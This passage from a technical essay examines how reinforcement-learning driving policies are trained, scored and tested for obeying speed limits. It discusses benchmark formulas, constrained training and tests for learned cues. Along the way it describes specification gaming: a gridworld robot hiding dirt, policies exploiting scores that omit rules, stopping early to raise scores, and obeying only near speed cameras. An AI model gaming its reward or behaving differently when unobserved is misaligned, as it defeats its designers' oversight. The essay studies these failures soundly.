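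Szepesvári also disagrees with the usual practice of updating the policy quickly and the multiplier slowly. Paternain and colleagues argue that methods that do this converge to the best solution. Szepesvári simulated a choice between two actions in which the right answer was to take each half the time. With the usual speeds, the policy kept swinging between always taking one action and always taking the other. With the speeds reversed, it settled on taking each half the time, though slowly and after some swings. The two positions are partly compatible, because the multiplier and the average return can converge even when the policy doesn't.

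In theory, a constraint on speeding does more than a penalty only when the designer allows a budget of speeding that only a mixture of policies can use up exactly. If the aim is no speeding at all, a fixed penalty works as long as it is larger than the most the car could gain by speeding anywhere on the training roads. In practice, a constraint is useful because the designer doesn't need to know that maximum gain. If the reward per metre doubles and the designer retrains the policy, a Lagrangian method can raise its multiplier from just above 6 to just above 12, while a fixed penalty of 7 would be too small to prevent speeding.

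That advantage normally ends with training, because a policy trained with PPO-Lagrangian contains neither the budget nor the multiplier. A constraint makes the policy more likely to stay within the speed limit on the training roads, but it is not evidence that the policy has learned the limit.

### Constraints in driving experiments

Recent driving experiments mostly constrain or penalise collisions and seldom report speeding, so they give only indirect evidence about speed limits. They do show what a multiplier that changes during training adds in practice.

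Zhang and colleagues compared PPO, PPO-Lagrangian and their own method on one CARLA map. Their method writes traffic rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, such as waiting at a red light until it turns green. A program checks each rule during the drive and issues a cost when the car breaks it. A speed limit doesn't need temporal logic, because the car's current speed is enough to check it.

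In Zhang and colleagues' results, the collision rate was 0.26 for PPO, 0.23 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.14 for the stricter version of their own method. But PPO completed only 1 per cent of its routes on average, and the other two about 8 per cent. The looser version of their method completed 24 per cent, with a collision rate of 0.17. All of these policies trained for 100,000 steps, compared with 300 million for CaRL, and had barely learned to drive. The differences in collision rate were also no larger than the variation between training runs. Zhang and colleagues list speeding among the violations they measure, but their results have no column for it.

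They also tested the methods on a simpler task, in which a robot crosses coloured zones in a required order. PPO-Lagrangian earned the highest reward there, 23 points compared with 18 for PPO, but incurred a cost of 57 for breaking the ordering rules. Its multiplier had fallen to zero. The multiplier is worth checking in any constrained training run, because when it is zero the constraint has no effect on the policy's training. Either the limit isn't binding or the cost function isn't counting the violations.

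*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison because its policies can drive. A simulated car turns left across traffic, earning points for speed and losing a point for a collision. The researchers tested the policies under normal conditions and then with an adversary that slightly altered what the car observed at a few critical moments. SAC (soft actor-critic) is another standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and CARRL is the researchers' own method. Speeds are in metres per second.

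| Method | Collisions, normal | Speed, normal | Collisions, altered | Speed, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0% | 13.0 | 82% | 13.4 |
| SAC | 11% | 12.8 | 57% | 13.0 |
| SAC with a multiplier | 4% | 12.7 | 32% | 12.3 |
| CARRL | 0% | 11.0 | 4% | 10.9 |

Under normal conditions, adding a multiplier to SAC seems to prevent about two-thirds of collisions while reducing speed by 1 per cent, but that difference is small compared with the variation between training runs. The benefit is clearer with altered observations, though the constrained policy still crashed on nearly a third of its drives.

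PPO had a perfect record under normal conditions but the worst record under altered conditions, so the normal test did not reveal the failure. CARRL did best in both, but it had trained against an adversary of this kind and drove about 15 per cent more slowly than PPO. Its constraint is also unusual because it limits how much an altered observation may change the policy's choice of action, and leaves collisions to the reward. A similar constraint could be harmful for speed limits if the altered observation were the posted number, because the policy should then change its behaviour.

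Training results and test results measure different things. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* reports how often its policies broke their constraints during training, which matters if training takes place on a real vehicle. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* tests finished policies on robot speed-limit tasks with new random seeds. Testing with new seeds shows whether the result depended on luck, but not whether the robot would respond to a different limit.

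### Ranking the objectives

Budgets and penalties both let some progress outweigh some speeding. A designer can instead rank the objectives, so that a lower one matters only when the options tie on the higher ones. If the speed limit ranks above progress, the car should obey it on both the motorway and the school street, whether speeding would gain 6 points or 9.

Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, tried this in CARLA with five objectives in order of priority: safety, risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. A network predicts the range of likely returns for each action under each objective. The method starts with the top objective, discards actions that are clearly worse than another, then compares the rest on the next objective. They trained the policies at some junctions and tested them at three others, with different amounts of traffic. The baseline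 trained on a weighted sum of the same objectives.

| Traffic density | Success, weighted sum | Success, ranked | Collisions, weighted sum | Collisions, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74% | 82% | 25% | 18% |
| 0.75 | 51% | 68% | 47% | 31% |
| 1.0 | 43% | 64% | 54% | 35% |

The ranked policy improved safety without reducing progress. In the densest traffic, it covered 69 per cent of its route on average, compared with 56 per cent for the weighted sum. Most of the improvement remained when the ranking affected only the choice of action and not training, so much of the benefit may come from the selection rule rather than from changes in the network's predictions.

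The word "clearly" matters because, without some tolerance for small differences, a tiny gain in clearance would outrank any amount of progress, and the car might never move. If the tolerance is too large, however, the higher objectives stop having any effect. Halving it from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the success rate from 58 to 68 per cent at the middle density. For a speed limit, the tolerance would set how far above the limit the car could drive before the ranking took effect, so it brings back some of the tuning that a ranking is supposed to avoid.

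The experiment doesn't show how ranking the objectives would affect speeding. Keeping to a target speed is part of the progress objective, which ranks fourth of the five, and Abouelazm and colleagues don't report a speeding rate. They also don't compare their method with a Lagrangian one.

Ranking constraints is most useful when two of them conflict. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) simulates a car with a limit on acceleration and a requirement to brake for pedestrians. If a pedestrian steps out late, the car can't satisfy both. With the braking requirement ranked first, the car avoided every collision and exceeded the acceleration limit as little as possible. A speed limit should probably rank above making progress but below avoiding a crash.

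### When the cost measures the gap exactly

A cost usually covers only some of the ways the proxy reward differs from the intended objective. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a small environment where the cost covers all of them. A robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of which are dirty. It can carry dirt to a bin, one piece at a time, or hide it under a rug. The proxy reward comes from a sensor that counts cells that don't look dirty. The true reward counts pieces delivered to the bin. The cost is 1 for each piece the robot hides, plus 1 if it is still carrying a piece at the end.

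Over any run,

proxy = true + cost,

where proxy means the total increase in the sensor's count. The proof goes through what can happen to a piece of dirt. If the robot delivers it, proxy and true both go up by 1. If the robot hides it, or picks it up and never delivers it, proxy and cost both go up by 1. If the robot leaves it alone, nothing changes. It follows that a hard cap of K on the cost guarantees a true reward of at least proxy − K on every run, which is much stronger than a promise about averages.

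A robot trained on the proxy hid two pieces and delivered none. A second robot, trained with a penalty of 2 per unit of cost, hid none and delivered two, but ended the run still carrying a third. This second method is a penalty in the terms used here because its multiplier is fixed, though Osei calls it a constrained method. A penalty is enough in cases like this because the true reward is exactly the proxy minus the cost.

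The experiment is weaker than the proof. Besides the penalty, the second robot had 800 training episodes instead of 500 and learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of each training batch, so the penalty may not explain all of the difference between the robots. The sensor's final count is reported as 23 for both robots, which can't be right if they started from the same layout and one raised the count by 2 and the other by 3. Both robots trained on only one layout, so the experiment doesn't show whether the second would clean honestly in another room.

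Driving rarely offers such an identity, because designers can't list every way in which a drive can score well and still be bad, and have no common unit for the ones they can list. It is possible to construct one for speeding alone:

distance covered = distance within the limit + distance above the limit.

Subtracting the metres driven over the speed limit from a reward for distance leaves only the metres driven lawfully. CaRL's reward does this once a car is 8 km/h above the limit. A hard cap of 200 metres of speeding per drive would guarantee that all but 200 metres of every drive were lawful. The subtraction is exact, but lawful distance is still only a proxy for good driving, and the car could do its 200 metres of speeding outside a school.

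## What does a good benchmark score say about obeying the speed limit?

Researchers mostly compare driving policies by their scores on public benchmarks, and most of these let a car speed on every drive without losing a point. The table covers CARLA, nuPlan, both versions of NAVSIM, and the newer AlpaSim challenge, which the research organisation KE:SAI runs with NVIDIA and OpenDriveLab. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) describes the challenge's rules.

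| Score | What lowers it | Cost of speeding |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, version 2.1 | Collisions, running lights and stop signs, leaving the road, driving too slowly, not finishing | None |
| nuPlan | Collisions, leaving the road, wrong-way driving, low progress, near misses, discomfort, speeding | At most a quarter of the score |
| NAVSIM, version 1 | Collisions, leaving the road, low progress, near misses, discomfort | None |
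| NAVSIM, version 2 | The same, plus wrong-way driving, running lights and poor lane keeping | None |
| AlpaSim challenge | Collisions, leaving the road, lack of progress | None listed |

### How the scores work

CARLA scores each route as R × P, where R is the percentage of the route that the car completes and

P = 1/(1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ).

Here nⱼ is the number of faults of type j and cⱼ is the weight of each such fault. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* sets the weight at 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting a vehicle, 0.6 for hitting a fixed object, 0.4 for running a red light and 0.25 for running a stop sign. Speeding has no weight. If a car drives a whole route at 70 km/h where the limit is 50 km/h, hits nothing and stops at every red light, it scores 100.

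A lawful car on the same route may score lower. At each quarter of the route, CARLA compares the car's speed with that of nearby vehicles and, if the car has been too slow, increases the penalty sum by as much as 0.4. If the surrounding traffic is speeding and the lawful car is penalized 0.1 at each of the four checks, it scores 100/1.4, or about 71. An older proposal, *Quantitative Evaluation of Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, does include compliance with the speed limit in its scoring, so this can be done in the simulator.

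NAVSIM isn't fully closed-loop, because it simulates each four-second plan without asking the policy for another. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, give the formula for version 1:

score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C)/12.

NC and DAC are factors for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. EP, TTC and C measure progress, time to collision and comfort. Progress carries five-twelfths of the weight, and the formula does not penalize progress made by speeding. Version 2 has nine components, which appear in the results of Xiaomi's *DriveZero* (2026), and none of them concerns the speed limit.

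In a demonstration by KE:SAI, the recorded human drove at 100 km/h, and a simplified NAVSIM score gave a plan to drive at 70 km/h only 0.70 out of 1. If the speed limit on that road were 70 km/h, the plan would lose 0.30 points for obeying it.

nuPlan multiplies a weighted average by factors that can cut the whole score to zero, for instance after a serious collision. With the weights that Jaeger and colleagues report,

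score = factors × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 4 × speed limit + 2 × comfort)/16.

Speeding affects only the weighted average in nuPlan's score, so a car that speeds can lose at most 4/16 of its score for it. According to *ASSCG* (2026), nuPlan averages speeding over the frames of a drive and deducts more as the excess speed approaches a maximum threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 8 km/h, the excess at which CaRL's speeding factor reaches zero. A car that is always 1 km/h over the limit loses about 3 points out of 100. A car that is always 8 km/h over loses 25, and so does one that is always 50 km/h over. If the car going 50 km/h over drives perfectly otherwise, it scores 75, about the same as the simple car-following planner in the *DriveZero* comparison (75.6 on one standard test set).

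nuPlan still favours the lawful car in most cases. It measures progress against the recorded human, so if the human did 54 km/h on a 50 km/h road, a lawful car covers 93 per cent of the distance and loses 2.3 points. Matching the human would cost 12.5 points for speeding.

### When a score leaves out a rule

A car can break a rule that a benchmark leaves out of its score and still score almost the same. Version 1 of NAVSIM, for example, measures driving direction but gives it no weight. Zhu and colleagues took plans that followed the route and shifted them sideways into oncoming lanes, keeping the speeds the same. Across 42 matched pairs, the wrong-way cars travelled an average of 8.8 metres against the traffic, and their mean score differed from that of the cars in the correct lanes by 0.00002.

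They then compared planners before and after reinforcement learning. The smaller version of ReCogDrive, which trained on the NAVSIM score, raised that score from 0.863 to 0.905, but its direction compliance fell from 0.980 to 0.967. Another planner, NoRD, improved on both. Optimising a score that omits a rule doesn't always reduce obedience to that rule, but any reduction won't show up in the score.

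The result was better where the score counted speeding. Plan-R1, a planner for nuPlan, kept to the speed limit more closely after reinforcement learning with a reward that used modified nuPlan weights. Its largest jolts got worse, but this barely affected the comfort component, because that component only checks whether motion stays within fixed bounds.

The most direct experiment involves red-light violations, which nuPlan's score doesn't count. In a separate set of training runs, Xiaomi's researchers added a reward for obeying red lights, and the violation rate fell from 3.88 to 2.03 per cent of scenes. The nuPlan score also fell, by 1.2 to 3.1 points across six tests, so choosing between the two policies by score would mean picking the one that runs more red lights.

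Some planners now use the score to choose a path while driving. Kirby, Boulch and colleagues (2026), in *Driving on Registers*, trained a planner called DrivoR to propose several paths, predict how each would do on components such as safety and comfort, and pick one based on those predictions. DriveZero's camera-based planner works similarly, with six components from NAVSIM. If one proposed path breaks the speed limit and another doesn't, none of those six components favours the second path for obeying the limit.

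### Stopping early

Until March 2025, CARLA multiplied the score by a fixed factor for each infraction. The CARLA team found that entrants scored higher by ending a drive partway than by trying to finish, because each further infraction reduced the whole score earned so far.

Jaeger and colleagues estimated the size of this effect for a long CARLA route with about 90 hazardous scenarios. A policy that handles 84 per cent of them commits about 14 infractions. Each infraction typically multiplies the score by 0.65, so the policy averages 0.6 points out of 100. By the same arithmetic, it would average about 7 if it stopped after 17 scenarios.

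The current formula largely fixes this. With a weight of 0.6 per infraction, the same policy averages about 11 points if it finishes and 8 if it stops after 17 scenarios. When infractions occur at a steady rate, driving farther always raises the score.

Stopping can still pay when the road ahead is worse than the road behind. Compare two cars on the same route:

| Car | Route completed | Faults | Score |
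|---|---|---|---|
| Stops just after halfway | 50% | None | 50 |
| Finishes | 100% | Hits two vehicles | 100/2.4 = 42 |

The stationary car gets no further deduction because CARLA ends the drive after 180 seconds without action, before the car reaches the next check for slow driving at three-quarters of the route. A car that finished the route but hit one pedestrian would also score 50.

The formula would matter if CARLA added speeding to its list of faults. At a weight of 0.4, one speeding fault would lower a perfect score of 100 to 71. If the car had already hit two vehicles, the same fault would lower its score only from 42 to 36, so speeding would reduce scores least for the policies with the worst records.

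### Scoring above a human driver

DriveZero consists of a policy called DriveRL, which Xiaomi trained with PPO in scenes from nuPlan, and a camera-based planner that learned from DriveRL's driving. On nuPlan, DriveRL scored higher than a replay of the recorded human drive in all six tests. In the first column of scores, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. In the second, many of them respond to the car in front.

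| Test set and driver | Recorded traffic | Responsive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Val14, human replay | 93.5 | 80.3 |
| Val14, DriveRL | 95.2 | 94.3 |
| Test14-hard, human replay | 86.0 | 68.8 |
| Test14-hard, DriveRL | 90.0 | 89.2 |
| Test14-random, human replay | 94.0 | 75.9 |
| Test14-random, DriveRL | 94.5 | 95.0 |

The human drive is the same recording in both columns, but its score on Val14 drops by 13 points when the traffic responds. This is because the simulated vehicles no longer go where the real ones went, and the recorded car can't swerve or brake to avoid them. Only the first column is a fair comparison with human driving, and DriveRL scores 0.5 to 4 points higher there.

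Human speeding probably explains part of DriveRL's lead over humans. For keeping to the speed limit, humans scored about 96 out of 100 in Jaeger and colleagues' replays, and DriveRL scores 98.8 on Val14 with recorded traffic. If both figures cover the same scenes, the 2.8-point difference adds 2.8 × 4/16, or 0.7 points, to DriveRL's lead in the total score. That would be a little under half of its 1.6-point lead on that test. Speeding explains a much smaller share of the human's distance from a perfect score, about 1 point out of 6.5.

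DriveRL also had an advantage over the human drivers in the recordings, who were not trying to satisfy nuPlan's thresholds. Its reward, like CaRL's nuPlan reward, resembles the score, with factors for speeding, time to collision and comfort. DriveRL also receives the speed limit of each stretch of road as an input. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024), which presents the benchmark, acknowledges that its metrics reward conservative driving and calls for finer ones to separate mere rule-following from desirable human-like driving.

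The result is therefore good evidence that DriveRL fits nuPlan's rules, including the speed rule, better than the recorded drivers did, but only weak evidence that it drives better overall. It doesn't show what the policy would do if the limit changed.

On NAVSIM, the best version of the camera-based planner outscores the human, 95.3 to 94.8, for a different reason. Its whole advantage comes from progress, where it scores 92.5 against the human's 87.5. It does slightly worse than the human on collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, and is level on comfort. Xiaomi shows scenes where the human hesitates although the road is clear, so some of the extra progress is harmless, but the score doesn't distinguish this from progress made by speeding.

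### Counting violations

A tester who measures speeding directly still has to decide what to count. Suppose three policies each complete 100 one-minute drives. Policy A is always 1 km/h over the limit. Policy B goes 30 km/h over for two seconds of every drive. Policy C obeys the limit on 95 drives and is 20 km/h over throughout the other five.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives with any speeding | 100% | 100% | 5% |
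| Time spent speeding | 100% | 3.3% | 5% |
| Time more than 5 km/h over | 0% | 3.3% | 5% |
| Average excess (km/h) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest excess (km/h) | 1 | 30 | 20 |
| Component in the style of nuPlan | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.95 |

The last row assumes that the benchmark averages the excess speed across each drive, compares that average with a threshold of 8 km/h, and gives no drive a score below zero. Policy C scores best because this minimum limits the penalty for its five bad drives, however fast the car goes.

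DriveRL's score of 98.8 is ambiguous in the same way. Val14 has 1,118 drives. The average would be 98.8 if 13 of them scored zero for speeding and the rest were perfect, or if the car were 0.1 km/h over the limit the whole time.

The score also depends on how the tester averages results. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, point out that when results are averaged by scene, one crash counts as a half in a scene with two agents but as a tenth in a scene with ten. They therefore also report results pooled over all agents. For speeding, averaging by drive gives a short trip down one street as much weight as an hour on a motorway.

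Some tolerance is reasonable, because a car that holds its speed close to the limit will sometimes drift over it. But with a tolerance of 5 km/h, none of Policy A's speeding would count, and 5 km/h is a sixth of a 30 km/h limit but only a twentieth of a 100 km/h one. It's safer to publish the figures with and without the tolerance. If the training reward also had a tolerance, the policy may have learned to drive at the top of it. It's also worth counting the seconds just after a limit drops separately, since a car may briefly break the new limit because it began to brake too late.

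In their red-light experiment, Xiaomi's researchers counted a violation only in scenes where the recorded human had obeyed the light. This is a sensible way to remove errors in the map or the labels. The same filter would harm a test for speeding, because people speed most where road conditions encourage it, and the filter would discard those scenes.

### None in 100 drives

Suppose a policy doesn't speed once in 100 drives. If its true rate is p per drive, and the drives are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when

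p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03.

After 100 drives without a violation, the tester can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a true violation rate above about 3 per cent. A policy that speeds on one drive in 40 could plausibly produce the same record. When there are no violations, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of drives, so showing that a policy speeds on fewer than one drive in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean drives. One violation in 100 drives raises the bound to 4.7 per cent.

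Only drives in which the limit was binding should count. If it was binding in 20 of the 100 drives, the bound is 14 per cent. Repeated drives on the same road also aren't independent. If the 100 drives cover ten roads, and the policy either always speeds on a road or never does, the tester has only ten observations, and the bound is 26 per cent.

Counting time steps makes this mistake on a larger scale, because a car that is under the limit now will almost certainly be under it a tenth of a second later. A hundred one-minute drives contain 60,000 steps at ten per second, and treating each step as a separate trial would give a bound of 0.005 per cent.

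### Do scores carry over between simulators?

General driving skill carries over to new benchmarks better than it used to. In 2025, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested a single Gigaflow policy on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, and it beat specialist policies built for each. In December 2026, Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues released an open version trained entirely on CARLA's maps. They report in *Announcing OpenGigaflow* that it matches Gigaflow and DriveZero on planning benchmarks it was not trained on.

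Policies that drive from camera images have made similar progress. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (November 2026) presents a policy that drives on six benchmarks with the same weights. On each, it performs about as well as the best policies that were also trained by imitating human driving and without tuning for any one benchmark.

Each of the six benchmarks has its own metric, so these results show that a policy good at one set of tasks is often good at another. We can learn little from them about whether a policy obeys the speed limit, since CARLA and NAVSIM don't score that.

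KE:SAI also describes a shortcut that could produce misleading results on speed. A policy trained on recordings tends to keep its current speed, because the human usually did. In a 15-second nuPlan drive, a policy that held the human's starting speed would often obey the limit as well as the human did, without using the limit. To counter this, KE:SAI withholds the car's speed during the first stage of training.

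### When the simulator is at fault

A violation or a crash in simulation may be caused by the simulator. Cornelisse and colleagues make this point about simulated traffic, noting that in the best models from a 2024 competition, about 4 per cent of simulated road users collided with something and 1 to 2 per cent left the road. Both are very rare in the recordings, so anyone testing a car among these road users has to work out whether each failure is real. When they trained simulated drivers by self-play instead, only 0.44 per cent collided and 0.31 per cent left the road in 10,000 new scenes.

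In replayed traffic, a car that obeys the speed limit can be hit from behind. Recorded vehicles don't brake for a car that wasn't in the recording, and Jaeger and colleagues note that they will drive into one that stands still. Suppose everyone in the recording did 54 km/h on a 50 km/h road. If a policy keeps to 50, the car behind gains 1.1 metres per second on it and, if it starts 15 metres back, hits it after 13.5 seconds, just before a nuPlan drive ends. Unless the benchmark excludes collisions that are the other vehicle's fault, the policy will score worse for obeying the limit.

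Attempts to avoid such accidents can have side effects. In DriveRL's training, a vehicle that appears partway through a recording enters the simulation only if the policy's car is within 5 metres of where the human's car was at that moment. A car doing 50 km/h where the human did 54 km/h falls outside that range after 4.5 seconds. From then on, no new vehicles enter, so the road is emptier than it was for the human.

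The software that turns a plan into motion can also change the result. Zhu and colleagues ran planners in the same scenes in two ways, once with the car placed exactly along the planned path and once with a controller driving a simulated vehicle along it. Some optimisations that improved results under one method worsened them under the other. On NAVSIM, which uses a controller, reinforcement learning raised the peak acceleration in one planner's plans from 1.14 to 2.84 metres per second squared, but the simulated car's peak rose only from 0.88 to 1.20.

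Checking a sample of violations by hand, as Sisask and colleagues did for red lights, is slow but can reveal such faults.

### What to publish beside the total score

For speed limits, a useful report would include:

- the share of drives and the share of time in which the car speeds, with and without a stated tolerance
- the distribution of the excess, including the largest
- the number of drives in which the limit was binding, and the upper bound on the violation rate that follows
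- the same figures for each posted limit, so that motorways can't hide residential streets
- the version of the benchmark, the type of traffic and the way the simulator executes plans
- the human's figures on the same roads.

Other summary numbers don't necessarily reveal speeding. *nuPlan-R* (2025) adds a success rate, the share of scenarios with a score above zero. Speeding alone cannot bring a nuPlan score to zero, so a policy could speed in every scenario and still have a success rate of 100 per cent. *nuPlan-R* also adds an "all-core pass rate", meant to show whether a planner does well in every respect rather than just a few. This rate would expose persistent speeding if the speed limit is one of the core metrics.

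There is also a good case for keeping a single score, because if every team chose its own measures, each could choose the ones that made its policy look good, and nobody could tell which policy was better. KE:SAI credits shared tasks with public rankings for much of the progress in computer vision and speech recognition since the 1980s, and the first NAVSIM challenge drew 463 entries from 143 teams. KE:SAI also concedes that an average depends on which tasks the organisers include, and that it can rise while a particular skill gets worse. Adding speeding to the formula would help, but somebody would still have to choose its weight, and as nuPlan shows, a policy could still trade some speeding for points elsewhere. Xiaomi's researchers dealt with their red-light result more simply, by publishing the violation rate next to the total.

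## How can a tester tell whether a policy has learned the limit?

A policy that never speeds on the training roads may have learned the limit, or it may follow some other rule that gives the same speeds there. To find out which, a tester has to run the policy, without further training, in situations where the possible rules give different speeds.

### Six policies that look alike

Suppose a policy trains on motorways with a limit of 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and on country roads with a limit of 22 (79 km/h). The car can reach 36, but bends on the country roads hold it to about 22. As in the earlier motorway example, the policy earns one point per metre and loses 7 points for each second of speeding, but here the simulator deducts those points only near speed cameras. Between cameras, heavy traffic always keeps everyone within the limit.

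After training, the car drives at 30 on the motorway and at 22 on the country roads. At least six policies would do that:

- one reads the posted limit and keeps to it
- one recognises the type of road and drives at the usual speed for it
- one matches the speed of the surrounding traffic
- one aims for 30 everywhere and slows only for bends and other vehicles
- one keeps to the posted limit near cameras and otherwise goes as fast as it can
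- one weighs the gain from speeding against the penalty and obeys when the penalty is larger.

Only the first policy has learned the limit. The last policy obeys it on the motorway because speeding there earns 6 points per second and loses 7.

### Changing the road, the traffic and the sign

The tests below start from a stretch of the training motorway near a camera, with light traffic moving at 30 m/s. The table gives the speed, in m/s, at which each policy would settle. A question mark means the rule is not enough to clearly predict the speed.

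| Policy | Limit cut to 22 | No traffic | Limit hidden | Car can reach 40 | No cameras or traffic | Straight, empty country road, limit 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the limit | 22 | 30 | ? | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Recognises the road type | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 22 |
| Matches traffic | 30 | ? | 30 | 30 | ? | ? |
| Aims for 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Obeys near cameras | 22 | 30 | ? | 30 | 36 | 30 |
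| Weighs gain against penalty | 36 | 30 | ? | 40 | 36 | 30 |

In the first test, the other vehicles have to keep driving at 30. If they slowed to 22, a policy that matches traffic would appear to respond to the new limit. The policy has already encountered a limit of 22 on the country roads, so only its use on a motorway is new.

The policy that weighs gain against penalty speeds up when the limit drops, because driving at 36 instead of 22 gains 14 points per second, twice the penalty.

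A tester can raise the gain from speeding, while keeping the limit the same, by making the car faster. Rewriting the reward would have no effect on a trained policy, so the tester has to change something the policy can observe, such as a top speed it receives as an input. Some policies also take the reward weights as an input, which allows a more direct test.

Changing the limit is a more informative test than hiding it. If hiding the limit changes the car's speed, the policy was using the number. But if the speed stays the same, the policy may still use the number when it is available and fall back on the type of road when it isn't. When a policy gets the limit both from a map and from signs in a camera image, the tester can set one to 22 and the other to 30 to see which the policy follows. This matters on real roads, where a temporary sign may contradict the map.

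The most demanding test sets the limit to 22 and removes both the cameras and the traffic. Of the six policies, only the one that reads the limit can be expected to drive at 22. Testing each change separately is still useful because it shows which rule a failing policy follows.

### The slope of speed against limit

A real policy may blend several of these rules, so it helps to have a measure that allows for intermediate cases. The tester posts several limits in turn on the same empty stretch, records the steady speed v at which the car settles under each limit L, and fits a straight line:

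v = a + bL, where b = Σ(Lᵢ − L̄)(vᵢ − v̄) / Σ(Lᵢ − L̄)².

Here L̄ is the average limit and v̄ is the average speed. The slope b is 1 for a policy that reads the limit and 0 for one that holds a fixed speed. The table shows five policies under four limits, on a stretch of road with cameras.

| Policy | Limit 18 | Limit 22 | Limit 26 | Limit 30 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the limit | 18 | 22 | 26 | 30 | 1 |
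| Drives 3 above the limit | 21 | 25 | 29 | 33 | 1 |
| Drives halfway between the limit and 30 | 24 | 26 | 28 | 30 | 0.5 |
| Aims for 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Weighs gain against penalty | 36 | 36 | 36 | 30 | −0.45 |

The second policy breaks every limit and still has a slope of 1. The slope measures whether the policy responds to the limit, so the tester also needs the violation rate to know whether the policy obeys it. The last policy's four points don't fall on a straight line, which the tester can see from a plot but not from the slope alone.

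Each posted limit has to be below the speed the car can reach. If the tester posts 40 m/s and the car can reach only 36, its speed will stop rising with the limit whatever the policy has learned. When averaging the speed, the tester should also exclude the stretch where the car is still adjusting to a new limit, since slowing from 30 to 22 m/s with gentle braking takes nearly 3 seconds and about 70 metres.

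Testers should raise limits as well as lower them. A policy that slows down whenever something looks unfamiliar would pass many tests with a lowered limit, but it wouldn't speed up on a country road with a limit of 30. Adding a sign of the same size but unrelated to speed would also reveal this habit.

### What to compare the result with

A policy can score well on a test by accident. In the CoinRun game described earlier, an agent that only runs to the right sometimes hits the coin anyway, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. In a later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), the baseline agent got the coin in 55.5 per cent of levels. An agent trained in the usual way got it in about 59 per cent, only 3.6 percentage points more, perhaps because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, 59 per cent would suggest that the agent was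 fairly interested in the coin.

A tester can compare the policy with a control trained in the same way but given a random number in place of the speed limit. The control can still learn what speed to drive from the road and the traffic. If it keeps to the limit on 90 per cent of the test roads, and the policy given the true limit does so on 93 per cent, then receiving the limit has helped the policy very little.

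To decide whether one particular car is fit to drive, the tester needs to test only that car's policy. To decide whether a training method teaches speed limits, the tester has to repeat the training with different random seeds, because the same method can produce policies that follow different rules. If five trained policies all pass, the tester can rule out only failure rates above 45 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If 20 all pass, the tester can rule out rates above 14 per cent with the same confidence. Averaging the slopes would hide variation between policies, since five policies with a slope of 1 and five with a slope of 0 have the same average as ten with a slope of 0.5.

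A policy may fail a test only because it can't cope with the scene, as the policies that Khanzada and Kwon trained often couldn't in an unfamiliar town. An unfamiliar speed can also cause failures by itself. In *Combating the effects of speed and delays in end-to-end self-driving* (2023), models trained to steer a small robot car at high speed could not reliably drive it slowly, although slow driving seems easier.

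A tester can check whether the car lacks the skill to keep to the limit by putting it behind a lorry travelling at 22 metres per second, with no chance to overtake. If the car follows smoothly, it can drive at 22 on that road. If it then drives at 30 on the same road with the lorry gone and a limit of 22, lack of skill doesn't explain the speeding.

### Cues that matched in training

The best-known precedent for this kind of test comes from Langosco and colleagues, who trained game-playing agents with PPO in settings where two cues always pointed to the same reward, then separated the cues without retraining the agents.

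After the first CoinRun result, the agent might have learned either to run right or to run to the tall wall at the end of the level, since the coin had always been next to it. To find out which, the researchers built levels in which the agent could pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went straight through and kept going right.

The critic, the network that forecasts the return during training, gave its highest values just in front of the wall. A tester who relied on the critic would have expected the agent to stop there. The policy and the critic had learned different cues, even though they trained together on the same reward.

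In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When the test maze contained a red line and a yellow gem, the agent went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Its training had not established whether colour or shape mattered. Similarly, if a driving policy has met a limit of 30 only on motorways, its training has not established whether the limit or the type of road matters.

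A policy can also learn to follow a cue that matches the goal only imperfectly. In a third game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agent still made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. A driving policy could similarly learn to follow the speed of other cars, since it usually matches the limit.

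It's hard to predict how much variety in training is enough to prevent this. When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment, placing the coin at random within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. In a maze where the reward was cheese, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a corner region, and the agent kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. Even if the limits varied somewhat in training, a tester still has to check what the policy learned.

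### When nobody takes off points

The policy that obeys the limit only near cameras is a version of what DeepMind researchers called the absent supervisor problem. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues built a set of tiny environments, each with two scores. The agent receives the first as its reward. The second, the performance function, measures what the designers want and is hidden from the agent.

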